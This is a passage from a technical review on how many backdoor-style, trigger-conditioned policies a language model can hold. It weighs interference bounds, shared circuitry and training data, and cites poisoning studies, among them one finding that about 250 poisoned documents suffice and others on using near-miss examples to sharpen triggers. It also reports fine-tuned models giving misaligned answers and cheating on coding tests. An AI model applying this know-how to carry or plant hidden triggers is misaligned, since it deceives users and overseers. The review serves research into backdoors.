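For each circuit, U averages the copies from the previous layer, w is the circuit's own d × d table of weights, and E writes the results onto the copies in the next layer. The formula includes all K circuits, whether or not they're active on a given input.

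### How the errors build up

Overlap is the first source of error. An active circuit's values spill into other circuits that share its neurons. For any one position, two circuits share a neuron with probability of about S²d/D, and the spill is then 1/S of the signal. The average squared error from one active circuit is therefore

(S²d/D) × (1/S²) = d/D

With z active circuits, an inactive circuit receives interference of zd/D on average. The number of copies cancels out of this average, but having more copies limits the worst case to about z/S. In the first layer, overlap is the only source of error, and K doesn't appear in the formula because inactive circuits contain only zeros and so add no interference.

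From the second layer on, there is also propagation error. By then each inactive circuit contains a little noise instead of zeros, with an average square of zd/D. Its weights are still part of W, so they process this noise as if it were a real signal and write the result onto the circuit's neurons. Active circuits use some of those neurons too. Each inactive circuit adds (zd/D) × (d/D) to an active circuit's squared error, and there are almost K of them, so the total is about

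zKd²/D²

Computing takes more of a network's capacity than storing does, mainly because an inactive circuit still has all its weights, while an inactive feature has a value of zero and causes no interference.

The third source of error is neurons that turn on or off at the wrong time because of interference. It adds almost nothing to the total estimate, because the estimates for the other two errors are high enough to cover it.

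Even the formula for propagation error holds only if the network stops most of the noise. If a neuron serves only inactive circuits, its total input should be zero or below, so the ReLU outputs zero and the noise goes no further. This requires each circuit not to respond to small disturbances while it's inactive. Noise can then travel only through the few neurons that active circuits use. Without this protection, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Kd/D) in each layer, which is more than 1 because Kd is larger than D.

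An earlier version of the construction, from October 2024, had a mistake in its calculation of how errors pass from one layer to the next. In a network built that way, the errors become too large after several layers. The corrected version works only if each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons. Both versions lead to the same general conclusion, that the circuits can't have more parameters in total than the network that contains them.

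### The bound on K

For an active circuit to work, its error must be smaller than its signal. If the signal has size 1, zKd²/D² must be less than 1, which gives

K_max ≈ D²/(z d²)

This formula concerns typical errors. Guaranteeing that no circuit fails on any input means replacing z with z² and lowers the bound further by a logarithm of K.

A network with D = 16,384, d = 64, and one active circuit holds 16,384/64 = 256 circuits if each circuit has its own neurons. The bound allows 256², or about 65,000. If the layer only had to store the circuits' values, not compute with them, the limit would be on the order of (1/d)·e^(D/8zd), or about a trillion.

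At the bound, however, the noise is as large as the signal, so no circuit would be usable. If the noise may be only a tenth of the signal, zKd²/D² must be 0.01 and K falls to about 650. The advantage over separate neurons shrinks from a factor of 256 to about 2.6. The result also depends heavily on the width of each circuit:

| Circuit width d | Separate neurons | Noise equal to signal | Noise a tenth of signal |
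|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 1,050,000 | 10,500 |
| 64 | 256 | 65,500 | 655 |
| 256 | 64 | 4,100 | 41 |

At a tenth, sharing neurons is worthwhile only if the network is more than 100 times as wide as each circuit. In the bottom row, separate neurons are better.

The squared error in active circuits grows with each layer after the first. With 655 circuits, the noise is 10% of the signal in the second layer and 30% by the tenth. Keeping it at 10% through the tenth layer would reduce K to about 73. Errors also vary between circuits. If they follow a bell curve, the largest of 655 is about 3.6 times the typical error.

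All these figures leave out constants and logarithms that nobody has worked out for a real language model. A missing factor of 10 would turn 650 into 65 or 6,500. The formula is more useful for showing how capacity should change with width, circuit size and the number of active circuits than for predicting how many policies a particular model can hold.

Assuming z = 1 also overestimates K, because a language model has to process grammar, facts and the user's request on every input, and this default computation is active alongside any policy. Counting it as one more circuit raises z to 2 and lowers K from 655 to about 330, and counting it as nine more lowers K to about 65. The default computation in a real model must be much larger than nine circuits of 64 neurons. A network could protect its policies by giving them neurons that the default computation doesn't use, but then the policies would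 have fewer neurons to share.

### A hand-built test

In December 2025 the construction's developers tested it by setting a network's weights by hand. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle once per layer, but only if its on/off switch was on. The network was 1,000 neurons wide and each circuit was 4 wide, so 250 circuits would fit if they shared no neurons, and the bound is 62,500. The developers used six copies of each circuit neuron and put in 557 circuits, the most that their method of arranging the copies allowed.

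A circuit counted as failing when its error was as large as the vector, since guessing the average would do just as well. With one circuit active, the average circuit passed for four of the five rotations, but all 557 passed only for the first two. With two active, all 557 passed only for the first rotation. With three active, at least one circuit failed on some input at the first rotation.

The error formulas were accurate while the noise was small, roughly when K(d/D)² was below 0.004. In this network that means fewer than 250 circuits, which is about as many as it could hold if each circuit had its own neurons. Beyond that, errors grew faster than predicted. Noise turned on neurons that should have stayed off, and these let through more noise, which turned on still more neurons. The designers call this a "seizure" and think it starts in the switches of inactive circuits. In a network with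 trigger-conditioned policies, the equivalent would be leakage that begins when the network mistakenly detects a trigger.

Extra layers for error correction might delay the collapse, but they only work for values from a fixed list. They could restore a switch to exactly on or off, but not a vector that may point in any direction. The designers doubt that many more independent circuits would fit even with correction. Their test suggests that D²/d² is very optimistic at sizes people can test. It doesn't rule out better designs, because the network was small and they chose a general method over the most efficient one for rotations.

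A better design exists for the case where exactly one circuit is active. Gibson (2025), in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, divides the layer into blocks and assigns each circuit a pair of them. The signal starts in one block of the pair, and a large negative input turns off every block in the next layer except its partner. The signal alternates between the two blocks, passing through one layer of the circuit each time. There is no noise because no other block is on.

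This shows that interference isn't inevitable when policies run one at a time, but the input must already specify which pair of blocks to use, so the design assumes that the network has recognised the trigger perfectly. The design also doesn't extend directly to several circuits active at once, and the default computation would need separate neurons.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

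People designed all the networks in these proofs and tests. Training might produce something quite different, and researchers have tried to find out with toy models. The best-known one, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 50 neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any one time. The obvious strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this strategy would, so it seemed to be computing all 100 in superposition.

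Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues found another explanation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026, first posted in June 2025). The toy model had a bypass that carried inputs straight to the output and slightly mixed them on the way, so its training target was in effect ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is the matrix that describes the mixing. The network got its low error by exploiting M. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the network did no better on sparse inputs than it would have by ignoring half of them. The advantage also disappeared immediately when they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it.

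In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the bypass and changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The usual loss squares each error, and theirs raised it to the fourth power. Suppose a network can make either one error of size 1 or two errors of size 0.7. The squared losses are nearly equal, at 1 and 0.98. The fourth-power losses are 1 and 0.48, which strongly favours spreading the error out.

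The network still ignored half of its 100 inputs when trained on squared error, but it handled all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Under the fourth-power loss, ignoring half the inputs would have given roughly 28 times the loss the network reached. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs, much like the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues had proposed. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activity onto another input's neurons, the output switched to the second input's every time. The network also produced only about 81% of each correct value, apparently because weaker outputs interfere less with the others. A network holding many policies might similarly accept weaker behaviour under each trigger to reduce interference.

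The two papers share an author, Heimersheim, and don't contradict each other. The modified toy model probably computes in superposition, although the original probably didn't. Language models are trained on neither toy model's loss, and it is an open question which toy model they resemble more.

Newgas (2025) had found a different solution a year earlier in *Compressed Computation*. He trained networks to compute a result for every pair of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs and three inputs active at once. Every neuron contributed to every result. Each neuron gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to the weights they give the two inputs, and adding and subtracting the classes' outputs in the right proportions gives the result. He estimates that this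 method is less noisy than the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues when few inputs are active. The network used the same method even when it had enough neurons to give every pair its own.

This may not count against the June 2025 construction, in which each circuit must use only a small fraction of the neurons, because Newgas's networks had only one computing layer, as did those of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. Propagation error starts in the second layer, so none of these networks had to suppress it. In a preliminary experiment, one of the construction's designers trained a one-layer toy model, and its circuits spread over many neurons. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate what a later layer receives, each circuit connected to only a few neurons. If larger experiments confirm this, networks do learn the arrangement the construction needs, but only when they have to suppress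 noise.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Hänni and colleagues mention experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to a layer's outputs hardly affected the final result. A network that corrects errors would behave like this, but they call this evidence weak. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also reported signs that large language models correct errors in particular features, according to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026).

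Other early results suggest that real models are far below the bound. One of the construction's designers has been splitting the weights of models such as GPT-2 small into independent pieces, and rarely finds more pieces than there are neurons in a layer, let alone the square of that number. He and his co-author suspect that models know so much because many of their abilities share general-purpose circuits. If they are right, policies in today's models may blur for some reason other than a lack of room for independent circuits.

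### Interference weights

When two layers both hold features in superposition, the connections between the features become noisy too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unwanted part of these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary. They trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. Each feature should have affected only its own output, but because their directions overlapped, each also had small effects on other outputs. These effects didn't help the network and often made its results worse.

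In a second network, trained from a different random starting point, the useful weights were again strongly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first. In more realistic cases, some interference weights are as large as some useful ones, so size alone often isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart.

This suggests a way to find out why one policy's trigger sometimes produces another policy. If interference weights are responsible, retraining the network from a new random start should usually move the problem to a different pair of policies. If the same pair is affected every time, a better explanation is that the two are similar or use the same mechanisms. The retraining would have to include pretraining, since fine-tuning the same model twice would keep most of its existing directions. So far this is an inference from one small toy model.

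### How this view differs from a budget of bits

The two views agree on how capacity should grow with size. With one circuit active, the bound can be written as Kd² ≤ D², where Kd² is the total number of weights the circuits have in one layer and D² is the number the large network has in one layer. In the worked example, 65,536 circuits of 4,096 weights each have about 268 million weights in total, exactly as many as the layer. Doubling the width of both the layer and its inputs quadruples the number of weights, and so quadruples the bound on the number of circuits.

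The views differ on what happens before the limit. If interference is the constraint, extra policies do some harm from the start. The noise grows with √K, so doubling the number of policies makes each one about 41% noisier even when K is small. This harm could be hard to see, because a reply may look the same until the noise is large enough to change a word. The hand-built network also collapsed quite suddenly once noise had activated the wrong neurons. To detect the gradual harm, researchers would need to track the model's word probabilities or the values inside the network, rather than just count failed replies.

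Similar policies may take little capacity to store, but they don't necessarily interfere less. The circuit bound assumes that the circuits' weights are unrelated, so that their errors partly cancel. Similar circuits can share parts, but their errors may also add up and increase the worst-case error.

The clearest difference is the role of z. The number of bits in the weights is the same whether a prompt contains one trigger or five. On the interference view, each additional active policy adds noise to the others, so a network that handles each trigger well on its own could fail when several appear together. A test of this would need compatible policies, such as replying in German and writing in capitals, since no network can write the same reply entirely in German and entirely in French. It would also need a network trained on only a few policies for comparison, because following several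 instructions at once may be difficult even without interference.

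## The view that shared machinery blurs policies before space runs out

The storage and interference limits are both based on the idea that a policy is something new that has to fit into the network. But a language model has usually already learned to write French, flattery and threats during pretraining. Further training can most easily produce French after a trigger by connecting the trigger to the parts of the network that already produce French. Policies connected to the same parts can then blur together, no matter how much space is left.

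A larger network might not keep similar policies apart. Suppose the network selects a policy by moving a layer's outputs along that policy's direction. A wider layer reduces the overlap that unrelated directions have by chance, but the directions for a flatterer and a salesman overlap because the two characters behave alike in the text the model learned from. If their overlap is 50%, selecting the flatterer also moves the outputs half as far along the salesman's direction, and a wider layer doesn't change that. A larger network might learn a finer distinction between the two, but only if the training examples reward it.

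Most researchers whose results support this view studied one or two triggers and made no claim about capacity, so a limit on K is an inference from their findings.

### Finding the parts that a trigger uses

The most direct evidence comes from *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, which a team at Inria in Paris first posted in February 2026. The team examined three Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Each model has two triggers from pretraining, each made of three Latin words. One switches English text to French and the other to German.

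The team used activation patching to find out which attention heads respond to a trigger. In the clean run, the model processes an English passage followed by the real trigger, and the team records each head's output. The corrupted run replaces the real trigger with a fake one of the same length, which should not make the model switch to French. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one head's output with its output from the clean run. If French becomes more likely, that head carries information about the trigger.

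The score for a head is

Δ = log p(y | corrupted input, head patched) − log p(y | corrupted input)

where y is the first token of the passage's continuation in French. If that token has a probability of 1% after the fake trigger and 10% after the patch, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3. An irrelevant head scores zero. The team used 1,000 passages and ten fake triggers per language. They patched in each head's average output over all the clean runs, so a head scored well only if it carried the same information whatever the passage was about.

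They then repeated the procedure without any triggers, comparing French passages with English ones to find the heads that control which language the model writes in. This gave them two lists of ten heads for each language, one for the trigger and one for the language itself. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share five heads contain 15 different heads in total, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

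Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about a tenth of a head on average.

The French and German triggers also shared heads with each other, and here the numbers rose with size:

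| Model | Jaccard index, French and German triggers | Shared heads out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.18 | 3 |
| 8 billion | 0.33 | 5 |
| 24 billion | 0.43 | 6 |

The two triggers shared more heads in larger models, whereas they should have shared fewer if the cause were a shortage of space. This is the best evidence so far that sharing comes from how a model organises its abilities, but it covers only one pair of triggers in three models, and the French results for the smallest model were noisy.

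The team also tested Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no triggers, and many of the same heads stood out. So the triggers didn't create the shared machinery for choosing a language.

### What is shared and what is separate

Two policies can use the same head without becoming confused, because the head can produce a different output for each. For each model, the team took the head that overlapped most and compared its average output in different situations. Its output after the French trigger resembled its output on ordinary French text, and the same was true for German. These similarities ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, where 1 means an identical direction, except for 0.13 for French in the smallest model. The similarity between French and German was much closer to zero, which means the head's signals for the two languages mostly point in different directions.

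This is a serious problem for anyone who treats overlap as proof of blurring. The team chose the Gaperon models partly because their triggers work reliably, and nobody has measured how often the French trigger produces German.

Removing the shared heads also made the models worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger, but it hardly affected French in the two larger models. The team proposes that the models learned from so much French text that they have several ways of producing it. If that is right, a policy based on a well-practised behaviour may depend less on any particular set of shared parts than one based on a behaviour the model barely knows.

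In May 2026 a second study from Inria, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the early layers, roughly 3 to 7, combine the trigger's nine tokens into one signal at the last token. This process is spread over about ten heads. None accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%.

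The signal then stays at that last token through the middle of the network. Corrupting it there, at any layer, removed nearly all of the preference for French, although this could also make the output incoherent. Yet the signal doesn't resemble ordinary French text. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that identify the language from a layer's outputs, and these recognised ordinary French text at every layer. After the trigger, the same probes classified the outputs as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. The neurons of the last layer then turn the signal into French words, contributing about 63% of the total effect.

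The researchers conclude that the trigger's signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's usual direction for French. The probe results support the weaker claim that the signal differs from ordinary French. Orthogonality is less certain because the direction for French was stable only in the first six layers, so the middle of the network had no fixed direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

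For this one trigger, only the output stage is clearly shared with ordinary French. The two studies' results for the late attention heads are harder to reconcile. The February ranking put most of the important heads in the upper third of the network. The May study found that attention contributed little there and more at layer 17, though its contribution at layer 17 was unstable. The studies used different measures, as one scored a single word of the actual continuation and the other scored an average preference for French words over English ones. It is still unclear how much the shared heads contribute to the switch.

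Sharing is probably least harmful at the output stage. A trigger for French is supposed to activate the same output neurons as French text, so two policies that both call for French can share those neurons without conflict. Blurring is more likely if two policies share the early stage, where the network identifies the trigger.

In the May study, the trigger succeeded 98.9% of the time with its three words in the right order. Four of the five other orders succeeded at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, succeeded 69.8% of the time. When the tokens were scrambled within and across the words, only 12% of prompts favoured French. The network apparently detects whether all three words are present and depends little on their order. If a developer had wanted the same three words in another order to select German, this detector would have confused the two, however many parameters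 the network had. Training on both orders might have produced a better detector, but Gaperon's training did not require one.

### How a narrow trigger brings a whole character with it

Answering in a particular language is a fairly self-contained behaviour. Characters share more machinery, because a model's representation of a person connects tastes, opinions, manners and morals. Training that changes one of these can change the others.

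The clearest example began with a December 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues on inductive backdoors, which Dubiński and colleagues describe and build on. The training set had 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each question came with the same unusual formatting instruction. Another 3,000 examples were ordinary requests with ordinary answers.

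After training on this mixture, GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When a question included the formatting instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies and gave misaligned answers to general questions in 11%. The ninety answers about Hitler's life had therefore changed how the model responded to unrelated questions.

The model already had a detailed picture of Hitler, so training could account for all 90 answers by connecting the formatting instruction to that picture. This is probably why so few examples had such a broad effect. It also means the developer doesn't fully control the policy's contents, because the character comes with everything the model associates with it. However, most replies under the trigger showed neither the name nor the misalignment.

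The poisoned fish recipes had a similar effect. Besides its hostile answers about fishing trips, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, even though the recipes contained no business advice. Misaligned answers became more common as the proportion of poisoned recipes in the training set increased.

Training on computer code gave much higher rates of misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of code containing security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions unrelated to programming. With 20% flawed code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time when told to put the answer in a code template. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training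 examples were flawed code.

A model can also pick up a triggered policy from a character who isn't the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about people giving and receiving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by quietly giving harmful advice. In ordinary conversations afterward, the model gave harmful advice 16% of the time after a user insulted it and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice 0.9% of the time after an insult. The stories never showed an AI behaving this way, so the policy must have spread from the fictional helpers to the model's own character.

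Triggers can also generalize to other instructions. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added to every training example. In nine of ten training runs, this mostly or entirely removed the persona when the instruction was absent. With the instruction present, the model called itself Hitler nearly 100% of the time. But other instructions also produced the persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the trained models but produced the persona in up to 90% of replies from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the trained instruction, produced it at substantial rates.

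Some of these models were evidently responding to a few familiar words and ignoring what the sentence meant. With a different instruction, which asked for answers that a well-known person of the 20th century might have given, only very similar wordings brought the persona back. The persona was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model recognised the instruction. Anyone counting policies that share machinery has to consider how similar the triggers are, as well as how similar the behaviours are.

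These experiments show that behaviours occur together, which is what shared machinery would cause. But none of them examined the models' internals, so they don't identify the parts involved.

### The case that learned behaviours stay apart

The main reply comes from work on behavioural self-awareness. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can describe a habit it has learned, even if its training data never described that habit. For example, a model trained to prefer risky gambles may describe itself as liking risk. If models can report their habits accurately, their representations of those habits are presumably distinct enough to tell apart.

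Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for these representations and found that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer was enough to make a model describe its habit. The model described it in 100% of its answers after training on risky choices, and in 85% after training to write insecure code. A rank-32 adapter on every layer gave similar results, 100% and 82%. Adding a single fixed direction to one layer's outputs had nearly the same effect as the rank-1 adapter, so each habit could be summarised as one direction.

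They then compared the directions for the two habits in a 32-billion-parameter model of the same kind. They extracted each direction in three ways, and when they used the same method for both habits, the similarities were 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01, about what one would expect from two random directions in a layer several thousand neurons wide. Similarities between directions extracted by different methods ranged more widely, from −0.27 to 0.19.

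The two habits were also separable when the directions were applied. Applying the direction for risky choices to questions about code led the model to report insecure coding in only 18% to 22% of its answers. Applying the code direction to questions about risk led it to report a taste for risk in 10% or 11%. When the researchers removed from the risk direction the part it shared with the code direction, the model still reported a taste for risk at least 92% of the time.

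This is good evidence against the strongest version of the shared-machinery view, in which everything a model learns passes through a few general traits. It also suggests that a pretrained model has room for habits that hardly overlap. But Bozoukov and colleagues trained each habit into a separate copy of the model. Directions that are far apart in separate copies might move closer together or further apart when one network learns both habits. The tests also scored the models' descriptions of their habits, and those descriptions are easier to separate than the habits themselves.

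The choice of habits also matters. Gambling and writing insecure code have little in common, so a defender of the shared-machinery view would expect a network to keep them separate. A harder test would use two similar habits, such as investing cautiously and investing nervously.

### Similarity, size and the number of policies

If sharing causes the blurring, the amount of blurring should depend mainly on how similar the policies are and less on K. Several experiments are relevant, but none varied both similarity and K.

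Zhao and colleagues measured similarity before fine-tuning. They gave a model one of 15 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), averaged its internal state over 10,000 web passages, and measured the distance from this average to the one under the default prompt. They then trained the model to show one of four behaviours under that prompt, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests. Across two base models, this produced 120 fine-tuned models. The further a prompt had been from the default, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to the prompt it was trained under. The correlation was 0.72 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.59 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in the Qwen model and a third in the Llama model.

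A correlation like this could have other causes, so they also changed the distance directly. They first trained the Qwen model to respond under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would by default, using web text unrelated to the behaviours. Then they taught it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt than elsewhere. With it, the difference was −0.1 points, so the cheating was no longer confined to that prompt. The gap shrank in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour they tried.

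A control experiment made two unrelated personas more alike, which left the mentor's distance from the default almost unchanged. The gap grew slightly for goblins and by 7.5 points for cheating, but fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points for flattery. Extra training can therefore weaken the boundary between prompts even when similarity hardly changes, though less consistently.

These results concern leakage, while *Story Imprinting* comes closer to crosstalk because it puts two competing quirks into the same weights. When someone uses the same phrase to tell them not to do something, helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive characters start talking about crows. After training, the ordinary assistant took up the helpful characters' quirk more often. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it took more from the dismissive characters. There were always two policies, and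 which one appeared depended on which characters the assistant resembled at the time.

Resemblance isn't always obvious to a person. In another version, the characters differed only in whether they had attended a famous university, a detail that played no part in the stories. The assistant picked up more from graduates of universities like Yale and Cambridge. A developer choosing distinct policies by reading their descriptions could easily miss such a connection, so any test of the prediction needs a measure of similarity taken from the network itself.

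The effect of size is less certain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave it on others. They converted each rate p to a position on a bell curve, Φ⁻¹(p), and found that the results lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on trained topic)

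The slope β describes how strongly the behaviour spreads. For each pair of topics, roughly the same line fitted all five models, whatever their size or design. If spare capacity kept behaviours apart, the larger models should have had lower slopes. However, the range of sizes is small, and the line was less accurate for a model left out of the fit. The line also describes how one behaviour spreads between topics, and two triggers might work differently.

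Their next experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that space is what matters. They trained only three layers at a time, either the first three or the last three. For unsafe medical advice spreading to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. If unsafe repair advice starts at 10% and the medical rate rises from 50% to 84%, the repair rate would rise to about 26% with the higher slope and 18% with the lower one. Both versions trained the same number of layers, so the amount of trainable space can't easily explain the gap. Changes in early layers presumably affect more of the processing that topics have in common. For flattery, however, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behaviour spread to new topics nearly in full.

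That finding also weakens any claim that sharing sets a fixed limit. If the choice of layers can reduce the spread, and so can a penalty for changing the default persona, as Zhao and colleagues found, then some of the blurring comes from the training method.

The prediction is hard to test because the number of similar pairs rises with K, the number of policies. If 1% of random pairs are similar enough to blur, ten policies (45 pairs) will contain 0.45 such pairs on average, and fifty policies (1,225 pairs) will contain about 12. A researcher who only added policies would see more confusion and might conclude that the network was running out of space, when the actual cause was the greater chance that two policies were near-duplicates.

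Testing this view requires varying the similarity of the policies separately from their number. One set of networks could hold ten policies each, ranging from near-identical personas in one network to unrelated ones in another. A second set could hold five, ten, twenty and forty policies, with the closest pair equally similar in every network. Bouger and colleagues, who removed their eight backdoors one at a time, had a small version of the first design, since the eight fall into four related pairs. If shared machinery is the limit, errors should rise steeply as the policies become more similar but stay nearly flat as their number grows. The errors should also affect the same pairs after retraining from scratch, and making the network ten times larger should reduce them only a little.

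## The view that training sets the limit by how well each trigger is learned

Much of the blurring described so far happened in networks that held only one trigger. The worst of the four triggers Zhao and colleagues used was a string of digits. After plain fine-tuning, the behaviour was almost as common without the string as with it, because nothing in the training data showed that the string mattered.

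On the training view, a network that holds many policies still has spare capacity, but it applies some policies in the wrong cases because the training examples never showed where each trigger's scope ends. Two findings support this view. A network can learn a new trigger from surprisingly few examples, and the right examples can make a very imprecise trigger more precise without adding parameters.

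### What one trigger costs

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Including repeats and runs on half or twice as much text, they trained 72 models.

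The score was the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly broken. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents never worked. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

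The pattern held for other behaviours. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, it took 50 to 90 triggered examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In a curve they fitted to these results, the number required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the data set's size, so it barely rises as the data set grows.

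Gibberish is closer to a fixed response than to a policy, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

### From one trigger to many

Each of those models held one trigger, so applying the results to K triggers is an extrapolation. The simplest extrapolation assumes that every new trigger needs the same number of examples, however many the network already has. At 250 documents per trigger, 1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text would fit about 6,200 triggers, and 1% of the 600-million-parameter model's text would fit about 290.

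On this view, the larger model holds more policies only because it trained on more text. If developers always use 20 tokens per parameter, K rises in proportion to N, just as it would if storage or interference set the limit. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to keep the training data fixed while the network grew. If training sets the limit, K should then hardly change.

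The assumption that every trigger needs the same number of examples is also optimistic. The fiftieth trigger has to differ from 49 others as well as from ordinary text, so it may need more examples than the first. Manoj and Blum's theorem suggests that the increase could be slight, because the number of examples per backdoor grows only logarithmically with the number of backdoors. However, the theorem covers yes-or-no classifiers that make no training errors.

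The order of training also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the triggered examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with many clean ones, the success rate fell to nearly zero. A developer who taught a network fifty policies one after another might find that it had lost the early ones and wrongly conclude that it had reached its capacity.

### Why a network needs contrast examples

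If every triggered example also involves the same task, a network can attribute the behaviour to either the trigger or the task, because the data fit both. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report a case where the result depends on this ambiguity. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from apparently unrelated output written by a copy of itself. In this case, a fresh copy trained on 5,000 of the lists never answered in German.

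They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users or for no named user. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The added lists contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so the copy learned from them that the behaviour depended on the name and not on the task alone.

Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model. The share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger comes up in ordinary conversation is

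L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p is the number of triggered examples, n_c is the number of contrast examples, and q says how closely the contrast examples resemble the triggered ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Since a name is a small part of a prompt, c is much larger than a. For illustration they set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 triggered examples and no contrast, L is about 3%. With 100,000 closely matched contrast examples it rises to 76%, and with 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) it stays at 3%. The experiments agreed on that last point. When general instruction data replaced all the contrast lists, the model never answered in German.

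This seems to conflict with the finding that the amount of clean text hardly matters, but Souly and colleagues' models probably always had enough text without the trigger for contrast. Each gibberish document began with ordinary text, and billions of other tokens had no trigger near them. In one of their fine-tuning experiments, where the trigger made a Llama model comply with harmful requests, they matched every triggered request with an untriggered one that the model had to refuse.

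### Near misses

Ordinary contrast examples teach a network only what to do when the trigger is absent. To learn how much of the trigger has to be present, the network needs near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but are paired with default replies.

Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a few batches made up entirely of triggered text. The model still wrote English on untriggered text, but a phrase resembling the trigger sometimes switched it to German. With further pretraining on ordinary text, the model quickly went back to ignoring the similar phrase nearly 100% of the time, while its response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

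In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with four backdoors, using both triggers and near misses, which are prompts that resemble a trigger but should not activate the backdoor. Each backdoor was the subject of a tenth of the training examples, split about evenly between the two kinds. One backdoor, for example, was meant to respond to an obsessive love of Harry Potter but not to the books as a topic. In tests, the finished model responded to every trigger and to no other prompt. Earlier in training it had misfired on a significant fraction of untriggered prompts, so more training eliminated the misfires without extra parameters.

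Training a trigger made of several parts requires more kinds of near-miss examples. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) used trigger words placed in different sections of a prompt. Without enough examples of incomplete triggers, one model misfired 100% of the time when two of the words appeared together in the wrong section. Fixing this required examples with the right words in the wrong positions. The Latin triggers in the Gaperon models worked in almost any word order, probably because of the same gap in training.

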